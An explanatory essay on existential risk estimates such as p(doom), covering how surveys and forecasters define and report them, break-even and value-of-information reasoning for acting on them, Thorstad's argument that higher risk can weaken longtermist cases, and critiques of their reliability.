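# Existential risk estimates and willingness to pay: whether numbers help reduce the risk, and what people would pay to lower it

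## What an existential risk estimate says

An existential risk estimate is a probability that someone gives to human extinction, or to another disaster from which humanity could never recover, usually within a stated period. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have published many estimates for causes including asteroid impacts, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Their estimates for the same cause can differ by several orders of magnitude.

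An existential risk estimate raises the questions of whether it helps anyone lower the risk and whether the people who would bear the cost of lowering it find that cost acceptable. The two questions belong together because a probability matters to policy only if it affects what someone does. A government might fund a telescope survey for asteroids, stockpile vaccines or delay the release of an AI system, and somebody bears the cost of each in taxes, lost profit or delayed benefits. Two people who put a risk at 10% and 1% may both want a policy if it is cheap and both refuse it if it is expensive enough. Judging whether an estimate is useful therefore requires knowing roughly what the action costs, and we can't tell whether that cost is reasonable without some idea of how much risk the action removes.

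### The event, the deadline and the assumptions

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. This definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape as existential catastrophes. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that no humans survive. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers, and definitions differ on how large that share must be.

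Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe are overlapping categories, but neither contains the other. Extinction is both. A pandemic that killed a fifth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered completely. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed rather few people. A low estimate for global catastrophe therefore does not guarantee a low estimate for existential risk.

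The effect of the question on the estimate is easiest to see when the same people answer several questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute also asked about an AI-related global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years (more than 800 million people at today's population). For this question, it asked for separate estimates for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one where it progresses rapidly.

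| Median expert: AI-related global catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could accurately quote either 62% or 0.08% from this survey, though neither figure is about extinction. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Each scenario assumes something about how hard the engineering will be and about what governments and companies will decide, since both affect which one comes about.

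The informal term p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, leaves all of this open. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, argues that people concerned about the risk should drop the term for that reason. Some people mean the risk over the next ten years, some over the century, and some over the whole future. Some report their inside view, which is the probability they reach from their own arguments before adjusting for other people's disagreement, and others report the probability they reach after adjusting. One commenter on the post would split the number into the chance that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) arrives and the chance of doom if it does. Two people can both say 10% but disagree fivefold about how dangerous the technology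 is. One might give general AI a 20% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, while the other is certain it will arrive and puts the chance of disaster at 10%.

Readers can mistake the time frame of a risk estimate even when the speaker is careful. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* collected statements that AI researchers made in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, "mostly due to actions in the next few to 10 years". Nautilus described both as ten-year forecasts, but Irving's ten years refer to the actions, and the deaths could come later. Irving (2026)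 repeated the figure of about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, in a sentence that gives no date.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Existential risk estimates are subjective probabilities, which express how confident a person is, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what they know. A frequency, by contrast, is the share of cases in which something happens. An insurer can count drivers to work out that one in ten thousand will die on the road this year, but nobody can count extinctions among ten thousand comparable civilisations. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance considers it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

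An existential risk estimate is a degree of belief, but it isn't arbitrary, because it has to be consistent with a person's other estimates and change in response to evidence. For example, anyone who gives a 10% chance of extinction caused by AI must give at least a 10% chance of extinction from all causes. Two reasonable people can still reach very different estimates because they started from different assumptions, and a single outcome will not settle which of them was right. If humanity survives the century, that would fit a 1% forecast of extinction very well, but it would not refute a 50% forecast.

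According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". These remarks are compatible if the 10% is read as a report of how worried a well-informed person is, though not if it is read as a measurement.

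Estimates for some risks combine frequency data with judgement. Astronomers can count craters and track nearby objects to work out how often large asteroids hit, but they need models and judgement to estimate whether an impact of a given size would kill everyone. An estimate for a pathogen that no one has engineered yet, or an AI system that no one has built, is almost entirely judgement.

MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, gathered every published estimate he could find and argued that even poor numbers are probably more useful for making decisions than words such as "plausible". For example, he hesitated over an entry for the physicist Frank Tipler, who had said that he now thought humans would be wiped out this century. MichaelA could not tell whether this meant a probability above 50% or only that the danger deserved more attention, or whether Tipler meant extinction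 or the end of civilisation as we know it. A number would resolve the first doubt but not the second, and MichaelA lists the difficulty of working out what people are estimating among his reasons for scepticism about the whole collection.

### Where the numbers come from

Most estimates come from an individual's judgement, from a survey of experts or from a forecasting tournament.

The best-known individual estimates are Ord's. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6 and breaks that figure down by cause.

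| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity (dystopias, nanotechnology and so on) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
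| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low and that he means to convey orders of magnitude. The largest, 1 in 10 for AI, is also one of the vaguer ones. His chapter concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, but it also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of AI, and it is unclear how much of this the estimate covers.

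AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the largest and longest-running survey on AI. It published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The following figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

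The spread of the answers is more informative than the median. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, reports that the median answer in 2024 was 10%, but a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. In the 2023 round, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in that round because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who already fear the worst.

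In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk in which participants stated probabilities, read one another's arguments and revised their estimates. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist put it at 6%. Estimates for extinction from AI alone ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

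These estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they answered different questions, so Ord's higher figure doesn't necessarily make him the most pessimistic. His 17% is for existential catastrophe from all causes over a hundred years. The surveyed researchers' 10% is for AI only and includes permanent disempowerment, and the main question set no deadline. The tournament figures, between 1% and 6%, are for extinction alone, from any cause, by 2100.

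Converting the estimates to a common time span does not fully fix this, because it requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the risk is the same every year, a risk *R* over a century corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/100), and Ord's 1 in 6 comes to about 0.18% a year. On the same assumption, a risk of 10% per decade, the bottom of Hubinger's range, would compound to 65% over a century. Many people who worry about AI would reject that calculation because they expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of systems smarter than humans, and the outcome to be settled after that.

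### Estimates that already include the response

Ord's 1 in 6 is his unconditional estimate of the probability that the catastrophe happens, so it already takes into account the efforts he expects people to make to prevent it. He compares humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and says he expects people to take one out in time. Without that effort, the risk would be nearer 1 in 3.

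Anyone deciding whether to make the effort needs the second number. The baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe if the action under discussion is not taken, and the risk reduction is the baseline risk minus the risk if it is taken. Write *r₀* for the baseline, *r₁* for the risk with the action, and *q* for the chance that the action happens. The unconditional estimate is then

*P* = *q* × *r₁* + (1 − *q*) × *r₀*

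Two forecasters can give the same risk estimate but disagree about how much a policy would reduce the risk. Suppose one thinks that a safety treaty would cut the risk from 20% to 5% and that governments have a 60% chance of signing it. Her unconditional estimate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. The other thinks the treaty would only cut the risk from 12% to 10% and has a 50% chance of being signed, so his estimate is also 11%. Yet she thinks signing the treaty would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points, while he thinks it would reduce it by 2.

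A low estimate may assume that governments will regulate AI, in which case it is not a reason for them to do nothing. One of Hanania's readers points out that some optimistic forecasters have surely allowed for the possibility that governments will ban or curb the technology. Some evidence of this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panellists explained that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post about p(doom) also sees a danger in high estimates, because people who hear one with no conditions attached may assume the risk can't be changed and give up.

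A questioner can ask for something closer to the baseline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered the original wording in 2023. Little of that gap can safely be attributed to the added word, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, answered in ranges instead of exact figures, and answered more than two years later.

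Conditional estimates can be misleading about whether a policy reduces risk. Governments are more likely to restrict AI if it already looks dangerous, so a forecaster who hears that they have restricted it may raise her estimate of catastrophe, even if she is sure that the restriction helps. A baseline risk has to be an estimate of what would happen in the same world if people did or did not act. For the same reason, the difference between the panel's estimates of 5% and 1% for its rapid and slow scenarios for 2050 does not measure how much a policy of slowing AI would reduce the risk. AI might progress slowly because the technology is difficult, and a law that slowed it would have other effects.

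Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a stated benefit, in this case a lower chance of catastrophe. Economists infer it from survey answers and from choices between money and safety, such as taking a dangerous job for a higher wage.

The value of a statistical life is the total amount people are willing to pay for many small reductions in the risk of death that together save one expected life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

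## When a probability helps someone decide

Many people who estimate existential risks do so because they want to lower them. A short argument sets out when an estimate can help with that:

1. The point of estimating the risk is to lower it.
2. An estimate lowers the risk only by changing what someone does.
3. An estimate that changes nobody's actions is therefore of no use for lowering the risk.

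The risk analyst Seth Baum holds a similar view. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), which summarises one of his papers, argues that quantifying a risk is important only when it affects decisions. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

Some people estimate risks for reasons other than lowering them. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, asked what forecasts of AI doom are meant to achieve. He thinks the most common use of predictions in general is small talk, and that people also make them to attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an economic forecaster of the early twentieth century, used methods inspired by Newton that did not work especially well, but he promoted himself effectively by heavily advertising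 his more successful forecasts. An estimate can serve any of these purposes without changing the risk. The argument applies only to people who want the risk to fall.

It is almost true by definition that an estimate works only through actions, if actions include voting, choosing a career and deciding what to research. But this claim is easy to apply too narrowly, because an estimate that changes nothing this year may settle a decision later, when an engineer invents a new safeguard or the price of an old one falls. An estimate may also keep people from abandoning something useful they already do.

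An estimate also has to reach someone who can act on it. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, points out that a decision-maker who commissions a risk analysis is at least waiting to read it. But people who analyse global catastrophes often do so out of their own concern, without a commission, and the leaders of nuclear-armed states tend not to make decisions in terms of risk analysis. Baum and his colleagues therefore also look for measures that decision-makers would want for other reasons, which may go ahead without agreement on how large the risk is.

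### The break-even risk

Baum's example of a decision that needs no estimate is switching off the light when leaving a room. It saves money, reduces global warming very slightly and has almost no downside. Estimates become useful when an action has serious downsides, because the decision then depends on how they compare with the expected benefit.

Suppose that an action costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of a baseline risk *p*, and that the catastrophe would be a loss of *L*. The risk reduction is *f* × *p*, so the action is worth its cost if

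*f* × *p* × *L* > *C*

The break-even risk is the baseline risk at which the two sides are equal, which is *C* / (*f* × *L*).

A hypothetical safety measure costs $100 billion and removes 5% of the risk of a catastrophe, with the loss valued at $1,000 trillion. If the catastrophe were otherwise certain, the measure would be worth $50 trillion, so the break-even risk is $100 billion divided by $50 trillion, or 0.2%.

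| Baseline risk | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 billion | −$50 billion | Refuse |
| 2% | $1 trillion | $900 billion | Act |
| 17% | $8.5 trillion | $8.4 trillion | Act |

Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 17%, which is about Ord's figure for all existential risks, should both accept, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than eight. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should refuse.

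Forecasters' actual estimates can fall on either side of a break-even risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists forecasts from the 2022 tournament for the chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000. For the chance of this happening by 2050, the superforecasters' estimate was 0.03% and the AI specialists' was 1.1%. If those were baseline risks, the specialists should buy the hypothetical measure and the superforecasters should not. For the chance by 2100, the estimates were 0.38% and 3%, and on those estimates both groups should buy it.

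The fraction *f* matters as much as the risk, because the rule multiplies them. If the measure removed 0.05% of the risk instead of 5%, the break-even risk would be 20%, and even the person who believes 17% should turn it down. Two people who compare only their values of *p* may therefore miss the source of their disagreement, which could be *f*.

Many actions also lower one risk and raise another, so a single probability is not enough. Baum gives the example of nuclear disarmament, which could make a major war less severe but more likely. Nuclear power stations reduce global warming but can help more countries build nuclear weapons. Restricting advanced AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also deprive people of technology that would have protected them from other disasters. Anyone considering such actions has to compare the sizes of the risks on each side, and Baum thinks this can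 require quantitative analysis, even though that is difficult.

### What better information is worth

The break-even risk also shows when it is worth paying for a better estimate. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker learns a fact first.

Suppose a minister is considering the $100 billion measure and thinks the baseline risk is either 2% or 17%. Both are above the 0.2% threshold, so she will buy the measure either way, and learning which figure is right would not help her decide.

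Now suppose she thinks 0.1% and 2% are equally likely. If she has to decide at once, she should buy, because she is equally likely to gain $900 billion or lose $50 billion, which gives an expected gain of $425 billion. If she could learn the true risk first, she would buy only if it was 2%, and her expected gain would be half of $900 billion, or $450 billion. The information is worth the difference, $25 billion, because it gives her a 50% chance of avoiding a $50 billion loss.

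That figure assumes perfect information. Suppose the minister can only commission a study that is right 80% of the time. If the result is 0.1%, there is still a 20% chance that the risk is 2%, and buying the measure still has an expected gain of $140 billion. She would buy it after either result, so the study is worth nothing to her. It would need to be right about 95% of the time before a low result could change her decision. Imperfect research is most useful when the decision is close. If she were instead unsure whether the risk was 0.1% or 0.3%, perfect information would again be worth $25 billion, but the 80% study would be worth $15 billion.

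*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applied this kind of analysis to global catastrophic risks, using asteroids, extinct comets and nuclear war as examples. In his decision tree, a funder first chooses whether to pay for research into the size of the risk, and then whether to pay to reduce it. He uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what the research could be worth, since real research always leaves some doubt.

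Barrett compares how much risk reduction each dollar buys before and after the research. He does not put a dollar value on the catastrophe, because published values for preventing one range from $10 billion to infinity. He finds that research is generally most valuable if it has a substantial chance of changing which measure the funder chooses, but that it can have some value even if the choice stays the same. This is because his method can count research as valuable for showing that the chosen measure works better than the funder expected. In the minister's calculation, such a finding has value only if it changes what she does.

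### Whether precision matters above 1%

*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it makes little difference where the risk from AI lies between 1% and 99%. Its author thinks even a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century would make AI the largest existential risk, because other risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, seem to be below 1%. The author also thinks AI safety researchers need to try as many projects as possible, quickly, at either end of the range. The post asks readers to name a project they would rule out at 1–10% but include at 90–99%.

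The ranking depends on whose figures one uses for the other risks. Ord put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so on his figures the risk from AI would have to be above 3.3% to rank first. One commenter pointed out that the largest risk is not necessarily the best one to spend money on, because the money might do more to reduce a smaller one. The author agreed, and knew of no work that directly estimated how much different projects would reduce the risk from AI.

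Another commenter, who works on setting priorities, reported the opposite experience and would happily take robust, widely credible estimates over billions of dollars for risk reduction. Funders use such estimates to divide budgets between causes, and the estimates can also help people judge whether an action would do good or harm. For example, someone who mainly fears that a rival will misuse advanced AI has a reason to build it first, while someone who mainly fears that any builder could lose control of it has a reason to slow down. The relative size of the two dangers also affects how long a company should delay a release for safety tests.

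The author replied that anything over 1% was enough to settle such questions, because a 1% chance of extinction ought to make everyone very cautious. That is true of precautions with a break-even risk below 1%, but some proposals are much more expensive. If the loss is still $1,000 trillion, and a long halt to AI development would cost $50 trillion and remove half the risk, the break-even risk is 10%. The people who believed 2% and 17% agreed about the $100 billion measure, but they should disagree about the halt.

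Whether to build a technology at all can also depend on how large the risk is. Suppose advanced AI would reduce all other existential risks by a combined three percentage points. Someone who thought AI itself added one point of risk would conclude that building it lowers the total by two points, while someone who thought it added ten would conclude that it raises the total by seven.

The author eventually accepted a weaker claim, that precision beyond the order of magnitude doesn't matter much. This claim is easier to defend, but the forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed even about the order of magnitude.

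A person who already knows how many percentage points an action takes off the risk doesn't need to know the baseline risk as well. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so the two cuts are equally valuable if survival is worth the same in each case. The author claimed that both would multiply the expected value of the future by ten, but only the second does, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%. However, people often have to estimate the number of percentage points by multiplying the baseline by the fraction of the risk that the action removes.

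### Yudkowsky's objections to p(doom)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, might seem a likely person to have popularised p(doom). He wishes people would stop using it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, another LessWrong post, reproduces his five reasons:

- The useful probability is the probability of doom given a particular course of action.
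- People with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
- The estimates are very rough, and forcing an intuition into numerical form may distort a person's thinking.
- Most people lack the training in calibration (matching stated confidence to how often one turns out to be right) that they would need to give a meaningful number.
- In practice the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", a badge that puts people under pressure when they should be thinking about the underlying questions.

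Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He was not particularly confident in his answer, and he thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers falsely implies that they matter more than they do.

Yudkowsky's point about courses of action is right and follows from the decision rule. But it is a reason to ask for two probabilities instead of one, rather than to stop asking. His doubts about people's training concern whether the estimates are reliable, not whether reliable estimates would help.

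He suggests that people exchange answers to a different question: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answers would probably be more informative than a probability such as 10%. One commenter described an argument about free speech that made no progress until he proposed specific mechanisms for social media. He and his opponent then quickly agreed on what to do.

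Other commenters found Yudkowsky's question hard to answer. He didn't specify whose policy he meant, and several policies might work together when none would be enough alone. One commenter asked whether a policy would count as preventing extinction if it left a 50% risk, or 10%, or 1%. Another compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France for fifty years. Answering it therefore still requires estimating the probability of extinction under the policy and deciding how much risk is acceptable. The question also leaves out price, and even the minimum policy that would prevent extinction could cost more than the people paying for it would accept.

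One commenter who defended numerical estimates thought it would be crazy never to give an overall probability of an AI takeover when discussing the danger. In practice, he most values narrower estimates, such as the chance of a bad outcome if AI systems turn out to have certain flaws and their developers adopt a certain plan. Such estimates provide both the baseline risk and the fraction of it that a plan removes, so they can be used directly in the decision rule. The post recommends at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the overall risk. A commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by then, and that listeners will keep mistaking the higher figure for a forecast.

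### When a higher risk does not strengthen the case

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) showed in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a higher baseline risk does not always strengthen the longtermist case for reducing it, although the decision rule suggests that it does. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, assumes that each century of human existence has the same value *v*, that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

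*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

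*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. In a more dangerous world, halving the risk is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is then likely to die out soon afterwards, so saving it gains less. In the decision rule, *L* shrinks as *p* grows.

When cuts are measured in percentage points, a higher risk weakens the case for making them. Taking one point off a risk of 20% is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a risk of 2%. Thorstad also considers futures that become more valuable over time, for example because the population grows. If the value of a century rises in proportion to its distance from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century of present-day human life at a risk of 20%, and 50 centuries at 0.2%.

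The result is different for someone who counts only the people alive today. Those people could lose at most the rest of their own lives in a catastrophe, and the danger in later centuries doesn't affect that loss. *L* is then roughly fixed, so doubling the baseline risk doubles the benefit of a given fractional cut. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses a method of this kind to calculate what a 1% fractional cut would be worth to the US government, counting the expected deaths and valuing each at $7 million. For a government that reasons this way, a higher risk estimate strengthens the case for reducing the risk.

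Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay constant. Many of them believe that humanity is living through a dangerous period, which Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils, and that the risk will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through it. Thorstad extended the model to allow for this. If the danger lasts *N* centuries at risk *r*, nearly all the benefit of a large gain comes from the term

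*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*

where *V* is the value of the safe future. The following table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in centuries of human life, if the risk eventually falls to 0.01% per century. The figures for a 20% risk with a temporary danger are Thorstad's, and the others come from putting numbers into his formulas.

| Risk per century during the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries | Danger never ends |
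|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 160 | 3 | 0.1 |

If the dangerous period is short, a higher risk gives people more reason to act, as they would usually assume. Someone who puts the risk at 20% then has eight times as much reason to act as someone who puts it at 2%. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the person who puts the risk at 20% has the weaker case, because humanity would probably not reach safety anyway. A longtermist who argues from a high risk therefore also needs to argue that the dangerous period will be short and that the risk afterwards will be tiny.

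Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that the risk will fall by several orders of magnitude. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on why it would, or why wisdom would reduce the risk that much. He considers the best argument to be an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people spend more on safety as they get richer. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while people who estimate high risks mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord thinks the risk from natural causes is only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century.

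Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission because many people who worry about AI expect its arrival to settle humanity's future, for better or worse, which almost assumes that the dangerous period is short. His result is a weaker objection to their view than to the view that each century will bring a new technology as dangerous as the last.

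The same reasoning applies when someone reduces one risk among several. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reconsidered Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of saving lives by spending $250 billion on protection against biological disasters. They assumed that the money would remove 1% of the biological risk and that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. In the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad assumed that total existential risk was 20% per century and that the spending reduced biological risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

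In this version of the model, the gain from cutting one risk by a given fraction is proportional to that risk's share of the total risk. Evidence that engineered pandemics are more dangerous therefore strengthens the case for biosecurity, but evidence that AI is more dangerous weakens it. Thorstad concludes that some people in these debates may have been making arguments that support their opponents, because those who want more spending emphasise how high the risk is and those who want less emphasise how low it is.

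Background risk can also raise the value of preventing a particular disaster. The American Economic Association describes a model in which eliminating one possible disaster makes a society less willing to pay to prevent another. If a society ended the threat of catastrophic climate change, it would feel safer and accept other risks more readily, so it would pay less to defend against asteroids. The two models disagree because Thorstad's adds up the value of future centuries, while the economists' tracks how a society's willingness to accept risk changes. A funder therefore cannot tell from a single estimate of the total risk whether to spend more on asteroid defense.

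### Attention, accountability and disagreement

An estimate can affect the risk indirectly even if it settles no particular decision. A high number from a credible person may draw attention to a problem and lead some people to work on it. *Precise P(doom)* accepts this use but doubts that greater precision is the best way to persuade anyone. Harford complains that talk of AI doom is distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and financial crises. If he is right, the extra attention lowers the total risk only if it does more good than it would have done elsewhere.

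Numbers can also make forecasters accountable. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that many experts' predictions were too vague to check. His remedy is to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to check a forecast of human extinction. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. These range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can observe whether the smaller disasters happen, and may learn something about the larger ones from that.

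Exchanging estimates can help people find out why they disagree, if they also explain their estimates. If one person says 0.1% and another says 50%, they at least know that they disagree about the danger, not just about what a remedy should cost. One commenter on the Yudkowsky post suggested asking people what would change their p(doom) instead of what it is.

Harford doubts that people usually go on to the explanation. He asks whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or a good way to avoid them. As an example of a useless number, he describes a large mainframe maker whose planners had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not considered whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly,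 a government could have an accurate probability of extinction and still have no idea what to regulate.

The work behind an estimate can be more useful than the estimate itself, and Baum says decision-makers are often more interested in it. To estimate the probability of nuclear war, he and his colleagues separated wars that a leader starts deliberately from those that begin when a leader mistakes a false alarm or a terrorist's bomb for an attack. They collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to either kind. They had not yet worked out how close each incident came to war, but the categories already suggest different remedies. A government worried about deliberate war has reason to work on resolving crises, while one worried about false alarms has reason to improve its warning systems and give leaders more time to decide whether to launch.

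## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to act on

The break-even rule is useful only if someone can supply a believable figure for the baseline risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can supply one for AI. When they republished the essay in October 2026, they thought that p(doom) was driving public debate and policy more than ever, and that the estimates had become no more rigorous.

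### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only about 20%. The choice is harder for geopolitical events. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could still count as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. Forecasters have also looked for reference classes for AI, and *Forecasting AI overview* describes an attempt that uses historical catastrophes and extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor think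 these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

Researchers can deduce the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. But the risk from AI depends on technological progress and on governments, and no one has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers estimate when general AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people could control it.

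The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. A sceptic might trust that judgement if the forecaster had a good record, but a good record in one field may not make someone reliable in another. If someone who had correctly predicted many elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that exaggerating small probabilities barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always states the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The first is the better forecaster, but only one event in a hundred falls below the second's floor, and the second loses very little on each. If the floor is ε, here 0.01, the first forecaster's average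 lead is of order ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Each would need to make on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, before that lead could be distinguished from chance. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, they would need about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If both answered the same questions, their scores on everything above 1% would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then give the better forecaster a 95% chance of winning under the logarithmic rule, and about 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%. So detecting exaggeration is hard but possible. But a good score on a thousand unlikely events, such as floods and bank failures, would not show that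 a forecaster understands AI.

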